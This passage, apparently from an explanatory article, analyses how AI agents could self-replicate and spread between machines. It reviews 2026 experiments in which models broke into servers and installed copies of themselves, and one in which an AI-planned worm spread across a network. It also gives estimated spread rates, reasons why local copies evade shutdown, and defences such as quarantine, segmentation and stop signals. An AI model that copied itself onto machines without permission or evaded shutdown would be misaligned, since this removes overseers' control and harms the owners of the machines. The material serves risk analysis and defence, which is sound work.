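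Experiments in 2026 combined the steps. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, had models break into servers and install working copies of a model there. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and had a freely available AI model plan its attacks. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap internet-connected devices for Anthropic. The table includes details of their study taken from *Relative Deterrence* (Henry, 2026).

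| Experiment | Conditions | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Servers with one deliberate flaw each and no defences | Best open model copied itself in 33% of runs where it did not refuse | 30 to 60 minutes per copy |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, each reachable from all the others | Worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average in seven days | About five days to reach half the network |
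| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Eight emulated devices with a trivial break-in | One large open model reached all eight in four of five runs | Estimated 28 to 150 hours to set up on real TV boxes |

None of these experiments measured R, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. But from the success rates we can estimate how many attempts each copy would have to make before someone removed it for R to exceed one. The best open model in Air and colleagues' experiment made 16 working copies in 59 runs, including those where it refused, so it would need about four attempts. A larger model made only 6 copies in 421 runs against the third set of servers, mostly because it refused, so it would need about 70.

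Four attempts could take only a few hours. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 industry report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If enough servers were as vulnerable as the ones in the experiment, copies could spread long before most companies noticed. However, a copy needs a powerful AI chip, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable.

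Slower copying gives defenders a better chance. To stop growth, they have to remove at least half the copies in the time it would otherwise take them to double. If the copies double every three days, removing 21% a day is enough, but if they double every hour, defenders have to remove half every hour. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on cheap devices. They projected that by the end of 2026, small models could match the large model's performance in their simplified test.

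Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account or slowed it by limiting how fast customers can use a commercial model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such a worm might keep running after its original attacker is gone, which would make it self-sustaining. Defenders could still cut off the paths it spreads along by isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws.

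These experiments measured whether models can spread, not whether they would try to without being told. Air and colleagues instructed their models to do so, and they report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes O'Reilly, a security expert who knew of no case outside a test in which malware had spread with its own local language model. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents acting alone. Who releases a worm affects how often outbreaks might start, but a criminal's worm can have just as high an R as one released by an agent acting alone.

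### Would limited computing power or better defences stop the copies?

Computing power limits what the copies could do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, would provide only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. An outbreak could involve a huge number of machines and still run very few capable agents. But Henry notes that a worm could infect many of these devices again after their owners restart them, so the outbreak might not end when it runs out of new machines.

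Internet providers could act even if device owners do nothing. A spreading model has to send large files between devices that rarely communicate, and Zhou and Freeman suggest that providers could detect these transfers and quarantine the affected customers. Detection would be harder between servers in data centres, where large model transfers are routine.

Defences can also be copied quickly. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), University of Toronto professor David Lie says AI can help fix the same weaknesses it helps a worm find. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their prototype to do this. But a fix has to reach the machines. The flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, had a fix months before either struck, but many owners had not installed it. Unlike a worm, defenders also usually need the owner's permission to change a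 machine.

### Who pays for control?

Operators may not use a control even when it is available. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. None enabled the isolation that had stopped the infection in their tests, and only three of the files restricted commands. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but such controls do take time. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before giving it up.

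Isolating an agent also protects other people's agents, because an isolated agent can't pass the infection on. If each agent has five contacts and operators clear half the infected agents per cycle, they would have to isolate between 50% and 76% of all agents to bring R below one, depending on the model. If they cleared only 5% per cycle, they would have to isolate 97% to 99%. Someone who owns ten agents out of 40,000 bears the full burden of isolating them but barely changes R. Satellite operators face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on disposal.

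Owners may also underestimate R by counting only their own failures. Suppose each failure at either of two companies causes an average of 0.6 more at that company and 0.6 at the other. Each company measures an R of 0.6 and expects the chain to die out. But each failure causes an average of 1.2 more across the two companies, so the chain grows. The companies would have to share their records to notice this, or cut the links between them to prevent it.

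Stopping agents can be dangerous if a hospital or power company depends on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an off switch often works for one model on known machines, but argues that shutdown is harder when several organisations' systems contribute to the problem, essential services have to keep running, or people have already acted on the results. Operators who expect a shutdown to be expensive may also wait for more evidence, which gives the failures more time to spread.

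A partial shutdown could interrupt less work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) suggests developing a quarantine that freezes contaminated agents and the work that depends on them, while other agents continue. Operators would need an accurate record of which agents have read what. Without one, they could freeze too little to stop the cascade, or so much that the quarantine loses its advantage over a full shutdown. Even without a shutdown, controls can reduce useful work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study in which defences against instructions that spread between agents also made it harder for the agents to collaborate.

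### What if every agent runs on the same model?

A harmful text can work on almost every agent even when the average success rate across texts is low. Suppose each failed agent contacts three others before someone clears it, and harmful texts succeed 20% of the time. If every text has a 20% chance with every agent, R is 0.6. But if the agents all run on one model, one text in five may work on all of them and the other four on none. The average is still 20%, but R is 3 for the text that works.

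*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends using different AI models and dividing a fleet into isolated segments. In the paper's mathematical model, a failure has the same chance of crossing each link, independent of the other links. A large outbreak reaches about 31% of agents if R is 1.2 and about 80% if R is 2. Splitting 10,000 agents into ten isolated segments of equal size limits an outbreak that starts in one place to at most 1,000 agents, even if R stays above one within each segment.

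Segmentation is the safer choice when agents share a weakness, because it doesn't depend on any of them resisting infection. Using different models helps only if their weaknesses differ. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one of the three routes of infection succeeded 87% to 91% of the time on four models from different developers.

Agents that check other agents may miss the same errors if both run on the same model. One correction to a shared model can protect the whole fleet, but only if the developer can find the fault, test a fix and replace the model everywhere in time.

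### Proposals and measures in force

Several proposals would make agents easier to trace. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms check who their customers are, or at least that they are human, so that a rogue AI cannot easily buy computing power or earn money. It also calls for ways to find the hardware a rogue system is running on. Identification can help operators clear failed agents sooner, though it doesn't lower R by itself.

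Most of the measures in use in 2026 seem to be companies' own. Microsoft's Agent 365 gives organisations a register of their agents, which could help them find and stop one. A register does not cover agents that nobody has entered in it, such as copies on hijacked machines.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down a system is fairly simple while it stays in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, shutdown may not be technically feasible, and the last resorts worth studying include switching off parts of the electricity grid. Such measures would themselves do enormous harm, which is a strong reason to act before agents spread that far.

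Another proposal is to place a stop signal where a harmful agent might read it, for example on a website. This could work on an agent whose owner is unknown or unwilling to help, but only if the agent comes across the signal and obeys it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) introduces KillBench, a test of whether agents obey such signals, and offers four signals as starting points rather than finished defences. A stop signal should not stop harmless agents, or anyone could use it to disrupt ordinary work.

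Rate limits have a precedent in financial markets, where CME penalises firms that send too many messages. For agents, limiting only the number of messages could fail to stop a cascade, since one message on a busy board may have thousands of readers. Limiting how many agents can read and pass on a text would reduce R more directly.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka also call for "population pacing", in which laboratories would keep deployments below the critical size suggested by their tests. They would also measure how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents, because faster removal raises the critical size and could allow far larger deployments. But estimates of the critical size are so sensitive that a laboratory would need a wide safety margin, and agents from different laboratories might work together.

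Adding agents gradually also helps where R does not depend on their number, because operators could measure R while an outbreak would still be small enough to clear.

Leading laboratories have moved away from treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. Anthropic downgraded this ability to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so the ability no longer delays a model's release.
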